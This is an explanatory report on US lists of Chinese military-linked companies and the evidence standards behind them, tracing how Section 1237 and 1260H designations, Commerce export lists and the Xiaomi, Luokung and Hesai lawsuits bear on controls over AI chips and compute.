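# Evidence standards for labeling companies military-linked in AI and compute controls

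## The lists, their legal tests and why chip controls use them

The United States government publishes several lists of foreign companies that it judges to have ties to a foreign military or to endanger American security in some other way. Naming a company on one of these lists, called designation, is an administrative decision. Officials gather documents and compare them with a definition in a statute or regulation. They don't present the evidence to a jury or have to prove that the company broke a law. The consequences depend on the list. Companies on one list lose their Pentagon contracts, Americans may not trade shares of companies on another, and suppliers need a license to ship American technology to companies on a third.

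The lists matter for AI because of the advanced chips that developers use, thousands at a time in data centers, to train and run models. The processing power these chips supply is called compute. A government that wants to keep compute from a rival's army faces a problem it does not have with missile parts, because the same chip can train a shopping assistant or a model that finds vehicles in satellite photographs, and an inspector could not tell from the chip which it had done.

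A government can refuse chip sales to a whole country, to particular users or for particular uses. Refusing a whole country requires no evidence about any particular buyer, but it cuts off hospitals and game studios along with the army. The other two approaches require someone to tell military customers from civilian ones before the shipment leaves. US rules combine all three. A list of names is the easiest way to sort customers, since a sales clerk can check a name in a minute but cannot audit a customer's research contracts. However, any mistakes in the list carry over into the clerk's decisions. A company that is listed without meeting the legal test (a false listing) loses business needlessly, while one that meets the test but is not listed (a missed company) keeps buying.

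### Military-civil fusion

China's national strategy of military-civil fusion, which Xi Jinping raised to state policy, makes it harder to sort military companies from civilian ones. It calls for civilian industry and the armed forces to share technology and resources. Kobes, Townsend and colleagues (2026) write in *Department of War Updates Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List*, a client alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, that the state directs civilian companies toward research with military applications, encourages or requires them to pass technology to defense programs, and ties civilian supply chains into military logistics. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) traces the idea back to Mao Zedong and argues that the resulting partnerships often do not look like traditional defense contracting.

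China's military-civil fusion policy gives the Pentagon a reason to suspect companies that have never sold anything to the Chinese military. But the policy is aimed at the whole economy, so many technology companies will have some link to it, such as a subsidy, a university partner or an address in a linked industrial park. Such links are therefore a poor way to identify the companies that arm the military. CSET favored a special legal category for companies involved in military-civil fusion, but warned that "indiscriminate or sloppy" use of the concept would invite lawsuits.

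### Six lists

Six lists come up in these disputes. The Pentagon has kept two of them, the Treasury Department keeps one, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, keeps the other three.

| List | Who decides | Test, in brief | Effect on an order of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1237 list | Secretary of Defense | Links to China's armed forces, ministries or defense industry | None directly |
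| Section 1260H list | Secretary of Defense | Meets the statute's definition of a "Chinese military company" | None directly, but a warning sign for the seller |
| Treasury list | Secretary of the Treasury | Works in China's defense or surveillance-technology sector | None; the list restricts trading in securities |
| Entity List | Interagency committee | Reasonable cause to believe the company acts, or may act, against US security or foreign policy | Seller needs a license |
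| Military End-User (MEU) List | Interagency committee | Is a military end user | Seller needs a license for specified items |
| Unverified List | BIS | BIS could not confirm that the buyer is what it claims to be | Extra paperwork, and no exceptions from licensing |

### The Pentagon and Treasury lists

The oldest list dates from 1998, when Congress used Section 1237 of that year's defense authorization act to require the Pentagon to name "Communist Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. The definition originally covered companies owned or controlled by the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, plus any that the Defense Intelligence Agency had identified in its publications. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), Congress decided in 2004 that this definition missed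 part of the industry behind China's military modernization. Congress then added companies linked to the PLA or to Chinese ministries, as well as companies owned or controlled by China's defense industry.

The Pentagon's determinations were due on March 1, 2001, according to FDD (2021), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, but the Pentagon did not publish its first list until June 2020. A listing had no effect by itself, but Section 1237 authorized the President to use emergency economic powers against listed companies, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes. In November 2020, Donald Trump invoked emergency powers in an executive order barring Americans from trading in the listed companies' securities.

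Joe Biden rewrote the order in June 2021 and made the Treasury responsible for naming companies. The Treasury's list is called the Non-SDN Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies List. (Unlike the Treasury's main sanctions list, known as "SDN", this one does not freeze assets.) The Treasury may name a company that operates in China's defense or surveillance-technology sector, or one that owns or is owned by such a company. The ban covers publicly traded securities and products designed to give investors exposure to them, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *DoD Expands the Section 1260H “Chinese Military Companies” List* (2026).

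Section 1260H of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021 created the list at the center of most of the recent litigation. The Secretary of Defense must publish it every year until the end of 2030, and the Deputy Secretary made the June 2026 determinations. Congress attached no penalty at first. Crowell & Moring, in *New Year, Updated List* (2025), called it primarily a "name and shame" list, and Morgan Lewis, in *DOD's Expanding List of Chinese Military Companies* (2025), advised that Americans could generally keep doing business with listed companies.

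Later laws gave the list its legal effect. Since June 30, 2026, the Pentagon may not enter into, renew or extend a contract to buy goods, services or technology from a listed company or anything it controls. On June 30, 2027, the ban will expand to goods and services that include a listed company's products, so contractors will have to search their own supply chains. According to Morrison Foerster, a related ban on Pentagon contracts with firms whose lobbyists also represent listed companies took effect on June 30, 2026. Since January 2026, contractors may not use a listed company's AI products in Pentagon work unless the Secretary grants a waiver.

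Other departments have begun to rely on the Defense Department's 1260H list. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Garcia (2026) of the D.C. Circuit noted that the Department of Homeland Security may not use federal funds for contracts with, or grants to, listed companies, and that the Department of Energy must withhold certain grants and loans. Under a biotechnology law, the White House budget office can name a company a "biotechnology company of concern" only if it is already on the 1260H list, and that label will shut the company out of much federally funded work. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2026) expected the direct contracting ban to have little immediate effect, given the kinds of company on the list. Listed companies tend to lose more when private customers leave because of the listing.

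None of these laws prohibits exports. According to Morrison Foerster, neither Section 1260H nor any related regulation independently prohibits exports to a listed company, so an American chip supplier could still sell to one unless a separate export rule prohibited it. A 1260H listing also doesn't put a company on the Treasury list. The President must report to Congress every two years on whether any 1260H company qualifies for that list, and a December 2025 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Divesting from Communist China's Military Act of 2025*, would add 1260H companies to it automatically within 90 days.

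### The Commerce Department's lists

The Entity List restricts shipments to the companies on it. The End-User Review Committee, made up of officials from several agencies, decides which companies to add or remove. Anyone sending a listed company an item under US export jurisdiction needs a license to the extent that the company's entry specifies, and can't use the usual license exceptions unless the entry allows them. The entry also states how BIS will review license applications, which can vary by company from flat refusal to case-by-case review.

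For chips, a control's reach beyond US borders matters as much as the license requirement, because much of the world's advanced chip production takes place in Taiwan, outside the ordinary scope of American law. BIS extends that reach by attaching numbered footnotes to some entries. Footnote 4 applies the license requirement to certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology, including goods that will be used to develop or produce parts or equipment the listed company makes, buys or orders.

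Many Entity List entries do not label a company as a military supplier, though. BIS can also list a company for supporting terrorism, for obstructing an inspection, or for conduct that conflicts with US foreign policy on human rights.

The MEU List is narrower. In China, a military end user is a branch of the armed forces, the national guard or national police, an intelligence or reconnaissance organization, or any other party whose "actions or functions are intended to support" military end uses. The last category can include private companies. BIS has warned that the list is not exhaustive. A supplier must investigate even unlisted customers, and must apply for a license if a customer fits the definition.

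A Pentagon label can still affect a chip sale. When BIS created the MEU List in December 2020, it said that a company's presence on the Pentagon's Section 1237 lists would raise a "red flag", requiring the exporter to investigate further before shipping. Kobes and colleagues advise clients to treat the 1260H list the same way. Morrison Foerster notes only that BIS took this view of a predecessor list. On either reading, the label prompts an inquiry but does not settle it, because a company can meet the Pentagon's definition of a "Chinese military company" without meeting the export rules' definition of a military end user.

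BIS sends officials abroad to check that exported goods are where they should be and that the buyer is genuine. If it cannot complete a check satisfactorily, it may put the buyer on the Unverified List. Suppliers can then no longer use license exceptions for that buyer and must collect a signed statement from it before certain shipments. If the host government keeps blocking checks, BIS can move the company to the stricter Entity List, even if the company has done nothing wrong.

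### What counts as a "Chinese military company"

Section 1260H has a definition in parts, and the Pentagon must satisfy each of them:

1. The company provides commercial services, manufactures, produces or exports.
2. It operates directly or indirectly in the United States or its territories.
3. Either (a) it has one of several relationships with a named Chinese state or military body, or (b) it is a "military-civil fusion contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base".

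The first two parts exclude few large companies, though Morrison Foerster reports that the Pentagon removed ten entities under the second part in June 2026 after finding that they did not operate in the United States. Most disputes are over the third part.

Route (a) covers ownership, control, beneficial ownership (holding the real economic interest behind a nominal owner), affiliation, and acting as an agent, officially or unofficially. The 2021 text did not yet include affiliation here, and it required the relationship to be with the PLA or another organization under the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. CSET read this requirement at the time as a deliberate narrowing from Section 1237, which had covered ties to any Chinese ministry, and thought the new list might be shorter than the old one.

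Congress reversed course in December 2024. It added affiliation to route (a) and put a string of civilian and police bodies on the roster, among them:

- the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service;
- the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which runs much of the country's industrial policy;
- the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), which manages the central government's stakes in its enterprises;
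- the State Administration of Science, Technology, and Industry for National Defense (SASTIND), which coordinates research on weapons, nuclear equipment and aviation.

SASTIND is a defense body, but SASAC holds stakes in railways, power companies and builders. Because the statute names SASAC, almost any central state-owned enterprise with American operations can qualify, whatever it makes. The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives SASAC's ownership and control as the only ground for listing the hydropower company China Three Gorges. Such a designation may be legally correct, but a chip exporter can learn very little from it about whether the company does military work.

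"Affiliated with" is looser still. In 2021, CSET complained that the concept was hard to pin down and suggested that a definition might help. Congress defined it in 2024 as "in close formal or informal association". The definition sets no minimum shareholding or time limit, and the association need not concern anything military. The only real limit is the word "close". The Pentagon also finds companies to be "indirectly affiliated" with a named body, which lets it build a case through an intermediary.

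Route (b) turns on China's fusion policy. The original law had eight categories of contributor, which CSET sets out in full. They covered companies that

- knowingly received state assistance through science and technology efforts of the military industrial planning apparatus;
- were affiliated with MIIT, including through research partnerships;
- received assistance, direction or guidance from SASTIND;
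- counted as a "defense enterprise" under a State Council definition;
- resided in a military-civil fusion enterprise zone, were affiliated with one, or received aid through one;
- held a military production license;
- advertised on military procurement platforms;
- or were, in the Secretary's judgment, otherwise appropriate to include.

A military production license is strong evidence of military work and an address in an enterprise zone is weak evidence, but the statute gives them equal weight because any one category is enough.

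The 2024 amendments also broadened this route. A company now counts as a contributor if it is affiliated with SASAC or the PLA, or if the Chinese government has selected it as a "Single Champion", a title for manufacturers that lead a specialized market. The Pentagon cites "Little Giant" status, a similar program for smaller specialist firms, as a form of knowing assistance. It is unsettled whether the Pentagon must also show that a company contributes to China's defense industry or whether fitting a category is enough, which matters a good deal for a company whose only link is a subsidy or a postal address. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Garcia (2026) assumed that contribution is a separate requirement because both sides agreed that it was, but did not decide the point.

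Under another clause, a parent company that owns 50 percent or more of a Chinese military company also counts as one, so the Pentagon can list a conglomerate based on what a subsidiary does.

The amendments require the Pentagon to publish a justification for each company it lists. Most of the justifications in the June 2026 notice are only a sentence or two long. They name the state body and cite the subsection, but rarely mention the underlying facts. Congress did not expressly require the Pentagon to warn a company before listing it, but the D.C. Circuit held in Hesai's case that the Constitution requires it.

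### How much proof

Legal systems ask for different amounts of proof depending on what is at stake. Four standards matter here, from the weakest to the strongest.

The Entity List's standard is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts". American courts use nearly the same language for brief police stops. An officer who sees a man try the handles of six parked cars may stop him and ask questions. What the officer saw doesn't prove that the man is a thief, but it is stronger evidence than a hunch.

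*Substantial evidence* is evidence that "a reasonable mind might accept as adequate" for an agency's conclusion. Despite the name, the threshold is "not high", as the Supreme Court said in a 2019 case about disability benefits. An official in that case had relied on an expert's estimate of how many jobs the claimant could still do. The expert had declined to hand over the data behind the estimate, but the Court held that the testimony could still count as substantial evidence.

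*Preponderance of the evidence*, the usual standard in civil lawsuits, means more likely than not. If two drivers blame each other for a collision, the driver whose account the judge finds slightly more probable wins.

*Proof beyond a reasonable doubt* is the standard for criminal convictions. If jurors think the defendant probably robbed the shop but can see a sensible alternative explanation, they must acquit.

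Substantial evidence is a somewhat different kind of standard from the other three. They set how sure a decision-maker must be, while substantial evidence sets how much support an agency's finding needs to be upheld in court. In Section 1260H, Congress gave the Pentagon no evidence standard. The Secretary "determines" who qualifies based on "the most recent information available", so the court's threshold becomes the working minimum. Two officials could read the same file, reach opposite conclusions, and both be upheld. A judge who upholds a designation has therefore found only that a reasonable official could consider the company military-linked, not that it probably is.

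### What a court may look at

A company that wants to contest a Pentagon designation usually sues under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on challenges to federal agencies. The judge works from the administrative record, the documents the agency had when it decided, and normally neither side can add to it. A company that finds a decisive document a month after its designation can send it to the Pentagon and ask for removal, but ordinarily cannot use it to win the lawsuit.

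Within that record, the judge decides whether the agency's decision was "arbitrary and capricious". A decision fails this test if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not mean it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. The judge may not overturn a decision merely because they would have decided differently. The D.C. Circuit calls review "extremely deferential" on national security and foreign affairs, so a company's best chance is to show that the agency misread a document. Disputing how much weight a correctly read document deserves is much less likely to succeed.

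Under *SEC v. Chenery Corp.*, a Supreme Court case of the 1940s, a court must also judge an agency's action "solely by the grounds invoked by the agency". Suppose the Pentagon lists a battery maker because a state fund owns 6 percent of it, and the ownership finding turns out to be wrong. In court, the government's lawyers point to evidence elsewhere in the record that the company supplies a submarine yard. Even if that evidence is accurate and a better reason for the listing, the judge cannot use it, because nobody knows whether the official who made the decision relied on it or would have.

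An agency that loses under this rule can try again. Courts usually remand the decision, which means sending it back to the agency, and the Pentagon may then list the same company because of the submarine contract. In *Chenery* itself, the Securities and Exchange Commission reached the same result a second time with better reasons, and the Supreme Court upheld it. A government loss in court therefore shows only that its stated case failed, and the company may still have military ties.

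Lawsuits are also slow. Hesai sued in May 2024 and was still in court in August 2026. A company that cannot wait may ask for a preliminary injunction, which suspends a designation while the case continues. It must show that it is likely to win, that waiting would probably cause it harm that a later ruling could not repair, and that fairness and the public interest favor the suspension. A judge who grants the injunction is predicting the outcome from an early review of the record.

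Some of that record may be secret. The December 2024 amendments allow the government to submit classified information to the court *ex parte* and *in camera* (to the judge alone and in private). The judge can then check whether the secret material supports the finding, but without help from the company, the one party with the knowledge and motive to point out a mistake, such as a confusion between two companies with similar names. In the DJI case, Garcia left it to the trial judge to decide whether a company or its lawyers may get some form of access.

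## Xiaomi and Luokung: the first designations blocked in court, 2021

On January 14, 2021, six days before Donald Trump left office, the Pentagon added nine companies to its Section 1237 list. They included Xiaomi, the world's third-largest smartphone maker, and Luokung Technology, a much smaller, Nasdaq-listed mapping and data company. JURIST's *US Defense Department blacklists 9 more Chinese companies with alleged military links* (2021) quotes the press release, which gave one reason for all nine: China's military-civil fusion strategy gives the PLA access to technology from companies that "appear to be civilian entities".

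The Pentagon had little experience designating companies under Section 1237. It revived the list only after four members of Congress wrote to the Secretary of Defense in September 2019 asking for it (Brunner 2021, *Communist Chinese Military Companies and Section 1237*). By January 2021 the list had 44 names. Most were state-owned enterprises, which fit easily within Section 1237's definition because it covers companies owned by the state. Xiaomi and Luokung had private owners, so the Pentagon had to rely on the definition's vaguest term, "affiliated with".

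Under Trump's November 2020 order, Americans had to stop buying a newly listed company's shares 60 days after its designation. The White House's *Executive Order 13974* (2021), an amendment signed the day before the January designations, also gave them 365 days to sell any shares they already held. The ban on buying Xiaomi shares was due to begin on March 15. The company sued on January 29, and it learned only through the lawsuit why the Pentagon had listed it.

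### The evidence against Xiaomi

In *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021), Judge Rudolph Contreras of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that the Pentagon's two-page decision document contained two facts about the company, both taken from Xiaomi's annual report for 2019.

The first was that Xiaomi planned to invest 50 billion yuan (about $7.7 billion), according to Brunner, in fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks and artificial intelligence over five years. The Pentagon's memo cited a department report that had classed both technologies as essential to modern military operations.

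Contreras answered that 5G and AI were becoming standard in consumer electronics. Xiaomi's main competitors already sold phones with both, and a phone maker that refused to develop them would soon be unable to compete. If nearly every phone maker invests in 5G and AI, whether or not it works for an army, then Xiaomi's investment is almost no evidence of military ties. The judge also worried that the same inference would cover any Chinese company whose technology had a military use, and perhaps American technology companies with Chinese subsidiaries.

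The second fact was that Xiaomi's founder and chief executive, Lei Jun, had received the title "Outstanding Builder of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics". The memo attributed the award to MIIT, the industry ministry, which it described as helping to manage military-civil fusion. This was the more relevant of the two facts because Section 1237 covered companies affiliated with any Chinese ministry. A close enough tie to MIIT would have satisfied the test even if the tie had nothing to do with weapons.

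But the award was poor evidence of such a tie. More than 500 entrepreneurs had received it since 2004, including the heads of an infant formula company and a well-known chili sauce brand, and a barley wine producer. A local district had nominated Lei, and a committee of officials from several ministries, not MIIT alone, chose the winners.

These details came from a declaration that Lei's cofounder, Bin Lin, filed during the lawsuit, so the Pentagon had not seen them when it made its decision. The government did not object, and the judge considered them. A court that kept more strictly to the administrative record might have known only that a ministry had honored Xiaomi's founder.

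The government's lawyers argued that the two facts were enough when read together and in light of China's fusion strategy. Contreras disagreed. Substantial evidence is a low threshold, but he thought reasonable minds "would be hard-pressed" to accept evidence he called paltry. The lawyers had also told him they did not plan, at that stage, to rely on anything else.

### The misquoted statute

Besides the problems with its evidence, the memo did not identify Section 1237 as the source of the Pentagon's authority, and it misquoted the definition it was applying.

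The error changed which company had to be affiliated with the defense industrial base. One branch of the statute covered a company "owned or controlled by an entity affiliated with the defense industrial base", while the memo's version covered a company that was itself affiliated. Suppose a shipyard that builds frigates has worked for years with a private manufacturer that supplies its office phones. Under the memo's wording, an official could ask whether that relationship amounted to affiliation. This branch of the actual statute would cover the manufacturer only if the shipyard, or another company tied to the defense industry, owned or controlled it.

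Contreras wrote that such errors "do not inspire confidence", but he did not base his decision on them. He was willing to treat them as clerical errors because he saw a more basic failure in the memo's reasoning. The memo listed the criteria and the two facts, then concluded that Xiaomi met the criteria without explaining how an award or an investment plan made the company an affiliate. In his view, that omission alone made the designation arbitrary and capricious.

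### What "affiliated with" meant

The U.S. government did not claim that the Chinese state owned or controlled Xiaomi. Lei and Lin together held three-quarters of the voting rights, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia had no evidence that either man belonged to the Chinese government or armed forces. The case therefore depended on affiliation, which Section 1237 did not define.

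The government's lawyers used dictionary definitions to argue that a company could be affiliated with the Chinese military establishment if the two had a "common purpose" or "shared characteristics", or if the company was "closely associated with another typically in a dependent or subordinate position". Xiaomi proposed a test from corporate law, under which an affiliate was a company that another company effectively controlled, or that had the same owner or controller as others in a group.

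Contreras chose Xiaomi's definition of "affiliate". The Pentagon's own regulations, several acts of Congress and a number of federal courts defined the word in much the same way, and one appeals court had recently rejected the "closely associated" reading. He also thought the government's definition would make the word much broader than "owned" and "controlled", the terms beside it in the statute.

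Under this reading, the evidence against Xiaomi was irrelevant, because neither an investment in AI nor a prize given to a company's founder shows who controls the company. To win, the Pentagon would have needed evidence of something like a state body that could direct Xiaomi's board, or a common parent that owned both Xiaomi and a military enterprise.

The narrow reading also has weaknesses. Section 1237 already covered companies that the PLA or a ministry controlled, so under Xiaomi's definition the words "affiliated with" added little beyond sister companies under a common owner. A Justice Department opinion that Contreras cited also helps the government somewhat. It described affiliates as having "a close association, such as" common ownership or control, which leaves room for other kinds of close association.

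A broader objection is that ownership may be the wrong test for Chinese companies. The law firm Linklaters, in *The Xiaomi States*, called the court's view "an isolated one" within the US government. In 2019, for example, the Federal Communications Commission judged privately held Huawei to be as much of a risk as ZTE, which was believed to be state-owned, reasoning that Beijing could demand cooperation from either. The committee that reviews foreign investments in American companies has also tended to treat private and state-owned Chinese buyers alike.

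If the Chinese state can make demands of any company in China, that may well be a sound reason to distrust private Chinese companies in general, but it gives the Pentagon no way to tell one from another. It supports a rule for the whole country better than a list of named companies.

### Deference and the balance of interests

In March 2021, shortly after the Xiaomi ruling, Brunner observed that the president had won almost every previous case involving the emergency-powers law behind the investment ban. The court could rule for Xiaomi without questioning the president's power to ban investment, because the ruling concerned the Pentagon's finding that Xiaomi fit the definition, which courts can review like other agency decisions.

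Contreras accepted that courts owe agencies more deference on national security decisions than on most others, and that a judge may not overturn an agency's choice between two reasonable but conflicting views. But he said that courts must still check whether the agency reasoned its way to a decision, and that the two-page memo contained no reasoning to which a court could defer.

Judge Contreras considered national security again when weighing the harm an injunction would do against the harm it would prevent. The government argued that blocking the ban would put "a corporation worth nearly $100 billion" ahead of the country's safety. Contreras was "somewhat skeptical" that weighty security interests were at stake. At the hearing, the government's lawyer had conceded that the Pentagon could not identify any transfer of technology from Xiaomi to the Chinese state. Contreras also noted that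 the Pentagon had not used its listing power for almost twenty years, then made a flurry of designations in the administration's last days.

The concession is the stronger of these two points, although the statute did not require a technology transfer. The years of disuse are weaker evidence because China's military and its technology industry had both changed a great deal since 1998, and a power that officials neglected in 2005 could have been important by 2021.

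Xiaomi could show that its losses had already begun. By mid-February its share price had fallen 9.5 percent, wiping out about $10 billion in market value, while the shares of similar companies rose. A European customer had withdrawn from a planned partnership, and two senior recruits had turned down jobs. About a third of the financing Xiaomi raised in 2020 had come from American capital markets. Because the government is generally immune from suits for damages, the company could not expect to recover its losses later.

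Contreras granted the preliminary injunction on March 12, three days before the ban was due to begin. He said Xiaomi had raised serious concerns about whether the Constitution entitled it to notice, but he did not decide the question.

### Luokung

The Pentagon made a more elementary mistake with Luokung, listing it under a name that did not exactly match the one in its corporate documents. Luokung sued on March 4, and the Pentagon corrected the name five days later. The correction restarted the 60-day countdown to the ban, moving its start to May 8, according to the law firm Willkie (*Luokung amends complaint to further challenge US sanctions*, 2021).

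Luokung argued that neither the Chinese government nor the military owned it, controlled it or was affiliated with it. Company insiders and institutional investors held most of its shares, and its chief technology officer was an American citizen working from the United States. It also had much to lose, since about $100 million of the $190 million it had raised since listing on Nasdaq came from Americans.

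The Pentagon had five pieces of evidence for designating Luokung, compared with two for Xiaomi. The Federalist Society's *Injunctions Highlight Challenge Targeting China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* describes two groups of evidence. Some pieces showed that Luokung worked on technologies "essential to modern military operations", the same phrase the Pentagon had used about Xiaomi. The others showed that Luokung had partners with ties to the Chinese state.

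Contreras, who also heard this case, rejected the technology evidence for the same reason as before, that a military use for a product does not make its producer a military company. The partnerships were potentially stronger evidence because they connected Luokung to other organizations. But a company can work with a partner without being under its control, and the judge found the connections too remote to establish affiliation.

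The government again asked for a broader definition. Contreras replied that the government's version "would have almost no limiting principle" and could cover every contractor of the Chinese government, according to the law firm Wiley Rein in *U.S. Government Agrees to Remove Xiaomi from Communist Chinese Military Company List* (2021). On May 5, three days before the ban would have begun, he blocked its enforcement against Luokung. He found, as he had for Xiaomi, that the Pentagon had probably exceeded its authority and lacked substantial evidence.

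Both rulings were preliminary, and neither case reached a contested final judgment. On May 11 the Pentagon agreed to take Xiaomi off the list. The South China Morning Post's *Nasdaq listing ban on Chinese mapping tech firm Luokung lifted* reports that Nasdaq dropped its plan to delist Luokung and that the company's shares rose nearly 20 percent on the news. In June, Luokung agreed to end its lawsuit after a new executive order allowed Americans to buy its shares again.

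### The June 2021 order

Joe Biden signed that order on June 3. It kept the ban on investment but no longer based it on the Pentagon's list. The law firm Pillsbury linked the change to the companies' court victories.

Under the White House's *Addressing the Threat From Securities Investments That Finance Certain Companies* (2021), the Secretary of the Treasury decides which companies to list, in consultation with the Secretary of State and, if the Treasury Secretary considers it appropriate, the Secretary of Defense. The order covers companies that operate, or have operated, in China's defense or surveillance-technology sectors, along with their owners and the companies they control.

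This test is mainly about what a company does, whereas the argument over Xiaomi was about whom it was connected to. The Treasury does not have to prove affiliation, so a private drone maker that sells to the PLA would meet the test even if no state body had any control over it. The Treasury can also list a company that has left the business, because the test includes the words "or have operated". The order does not define either sector, however, so the Treasury decides how much defense work makes a company part of one.

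Biden attached an initial list of 59 companies without explaining why each was chosen. The list included Huawei, the chipmaker SMIC, the server maker Inspur and many state-owned arms manufacturers, but not Xiaomi or Luokung.

### Congress widens the definition

The rulings also prompted proposals to make designation easier. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former Commerce Department official, testified that Congress could loosen the definition and reduce the Pentagon's burden of proof. The Federalist Society commentary suggested borrowing the Entity List's standard, "reasonable cause to believe".

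In December 2024, Congress amended Section 1260H to count any "close formal or informal association" as affiliation, but left the standard of proof unchanged. Whether or not legislators had Xiaomi in mind, the new definition is very close to the reading the government unsuccessfully argued for in 2021. It is looser in one respect, because the dictionary definition the government cited described an affiliate as typically "dependent or subordinate", and Congress included no such condition.

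Luokung's partnerships would be stronger evidence under the new wording, because the Pentagon would no longer have to show that a partner controlled the company. Xiaomi's case is less clear. MIIT is one of the bodies named in the amended law, but a prize that a committee gives to hundreds of business people is weak evidence of a close association with one ministry. Contreras left open whether Xiaomi would have met even the government's definition.

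A broader definition also does not correct a memo that misstates its sources or fails to explain how the facts support its conclusion. In August 2026, with the broader definition in force, another judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia quoted Contreras's remark about careless errors when he suspended the designation of the drug-services company WuXi AppTec.

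## Hesai: what the law's words cover and when a company must be heard

Xiaomi and Luokung won their cases under Section 1237. Hesai Technology's lawsuit tested a newer law, Section 1260H, which, unlike Section 1237, mentions military-civil fusion. Hesai, a Shanghai company listed on Nasdaq, makes lidar sensors, which use laser pulses to measure distances and build a three-dimensional picture of their surroundings. Most of its sensors go to carmakers and robotaxi companies, which use them for self-driving or driver assistance.

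The Pentagon listed Hesai on January 31, 2024, and the company found out when the list became public. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Pentagon Defends Addition of Hesai Technology to Chinese Military Company List* (2024), a Pentagon spokesman said Hesai's activities "met the definition of a Chinese military company contained in the statute". In March Hesai sent the Pentagon a rebuttal with a sworn declaration from its chief executive, and in May it sued.

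Judge Paul Friedman of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia writes in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2025) that the Pentagon's original decision had a single ground, that Hesai was affiliated with MIIT, China's industry ministry. He also recounts that in August 2024 he refused to add Hesai's rebuttal letter to the administrative record because the Pentagon had made its decision before the letter arrived. But WTTL's *Chinese Sensor Firm Gets DoD Relief*, citing the Financial Times, reported that month that government lawyers had concluded they could not win the case.

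Eleven days before a scheduled hearing in September, the Pentagon asked for a postponement, saying it had new information. On October 15 it removed Hesai from the list and relisted it the same day on new grounds. In *Litigators of the Week* (Todd, 2026), Hesai's lawyer, James Tysse, said the company's side was elated, then crushed hours later. The Pentagon then published the removal and the relisting in the wrong order and had to issue a third notice to clarify that Hesai was still listed.

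An agency that loses under the *Chenery* rule can reissue its decision with better reasons. Here the Pentagon replaced its reasons before the judge could rule on the old ones, and the lawsuit largely started again. Hesai benefited somewhat from the switch because its letters had arrived in time to be included in the record for the second decision.

### An address in a fusion zone

In its new decision, the Pentagon put Hesai in four of the statute's categories of military-civil fusion contributor: those covering state assistance, affiliation with MIIT, ties to a fusion enterprise zone and advertising on a military procurement platform. It also found separately that Hesai contributed to China's defense industrial base, which it had not found in its first decision.

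Friedman ruled for the Pentagon in July 2025. He applied the law as it stood before the December 2024 amendments because the Pentagon had relisted Hesai before then. One category was enough to support the listing, so he decided only whether Hesai resided in a fusion zone. He did not define "affiliated" or "assistance", although the parties had argued at length over both. The Pentagon had asked for a broad definition of "affiliated" based on the word's ordinary meaning, according to Trade Law Daily's *DOD Backs Designation of Lidar Firm as Chinese Military Company* (2025). The December 2024 amendments settled that argument for later designations.

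The zone finding concerned two development centers that Hesai had built or planned to build, one in the Chongqing Economic Development Zone and one in Shanghai's Jiading Industrial Zone. Friedman accepted the Pentagon's definition of a fusion zone as territory the Chinese government sets up to advance military-civil fusion through economic activity. The evidence for Chongqing was a local five-year plan that named military-civilian innovation among its key tasks. The evidence for Jiading was an article about a new alliance of companies working on civil-military integration.

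Hesai replied that the Jiading article described one industrial park inside the zone, and that it had no facility in that park. Judge Friedman noted that only 14 of the alliance's 24 projects were in the park, so the zone presumably had military-civilian projects elsewhere. Hesai also said that Amazon Web Services, Volvo and Qualcomm had operations in these zones, and that it would be absurd to treat them as military-civil fusion contributors. But the statute covers companies "residing in" a zone, and Friedman would not add a requirement that Congress had left out. He looked for a military connection in the next part of the definition instead.

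### What it means to contribute

A listed company must be a military-civil fusion contributor "to the Chinese defense industrial base", and Hesai and the Pentagon disagreed about what the quoted words added. The Pentagon first argued that they added nothing, because any company in one of the law's categories of fusion contributor automatically contributed to that base. Judge Friedman rejected this reading because it would make half the clause meaningless.

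The Pentagon's fallback argument was that a company contributes if it makes anything with both civilian and military uses. A tent maker would qualify under that reading because soldiers use tents. Hesai wanted to count only companies that supply the Chinese government or military for defense purposes, which would cover the tent maker only if it did so. Friedman thought that the Pentagon's reading had no limit, since nearly every product has some military use, and that Hesai's was too narrow for a law about military-civil fusion.

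He chose a test between the two. A company contributes if it makes a product or technology with "substantial military application or benefit", even if the military neither buys nor uses that company's version. He drew this partly from the Pentagon's own dictionary, which defines a defense industrial base by what companies can produce, whether or not they have military contracts. He did not say how to measure "substantial". A court could consider how many military systems use a technology or how much they depend on it, and the two measures could give different answers for the same product.

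### The evidence about lidar

The Pentagon relied mainly on three documents to show that Hesai met this part of the definition. Two of them provided little support. Hesai's profile in PitchBook, a commercial database of companies, did not contain the word "military". An article on an optics website described military uses for a laser found in some lidar products, but did not mention Hesai.

The third document was an article from the news site Defense One. It explained lidar's military uses, especially in autonomous vehicles, and described Hesai's market gains. It also warned that lidar collects data useful for intelligence, and briefly suggested a link between Hesai and China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a PLA supplier. Friedman asked the government's lawyer what else in the record showed that Hesai contributed to the defense industrial base. The lawyer answered that the finding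 was "primarily concerned with that article".

Yet the Pentagon did not add the article to the record until three weeks after Hesai filed its main brief, which it blamed on an administrative error. Friedman called the omission "perplexing" but considered the article anyway, because it supported a claim already in the Pentagon's decision and did not introduce a new one.

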